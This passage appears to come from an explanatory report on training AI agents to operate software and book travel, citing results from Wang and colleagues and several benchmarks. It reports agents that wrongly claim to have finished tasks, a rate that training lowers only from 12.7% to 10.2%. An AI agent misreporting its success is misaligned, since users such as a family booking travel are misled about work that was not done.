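Specialised training data most clearly reduces errors in operating software. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the share of runs in which the agent got stuck repeating itself fell from 16.1% to 8.5%. Practice also taught models to find a missing field, keep looking when an option wasn't visible and click the last button. Several ClawBench failures were of this kind, including the case of the agent that sent nearly the same command more than a hundred times.

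Agents improved less at accurately reporting whether they had succeeded. The share of runs in which Wang and colleagues' model wrongly reported finishing fell only from 12.7% to 10.2%, so a family using it to book travel would still have to check that the ticket exists.

The trained model ran out of steps in 613 failed runs, and in 511 of these it had made no measurable progress in the last ten steps. When the researchers allowed 15 more steps, it completed only 18 of the 613. Together with the hardest MobileGym tasks, where performance barely improved, this is evidence against the idea that more training of the same kind would remove the remaining failures.

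For trips with many linked requirements, training has raised pass rates a lot under TravelPlanner's fixed rules but very little on RETAIL. Programs that enforce the budget and timetable have helped at least as much. Training has helped agents act on preferences that a traveller states, but these experiments offer little evidence that it helps with preferences the traveller hasn't mentioned or formed. Even if an agent practised on a perfect copy of United's website until it made no mistakes, the airline could still cancel the ticket.
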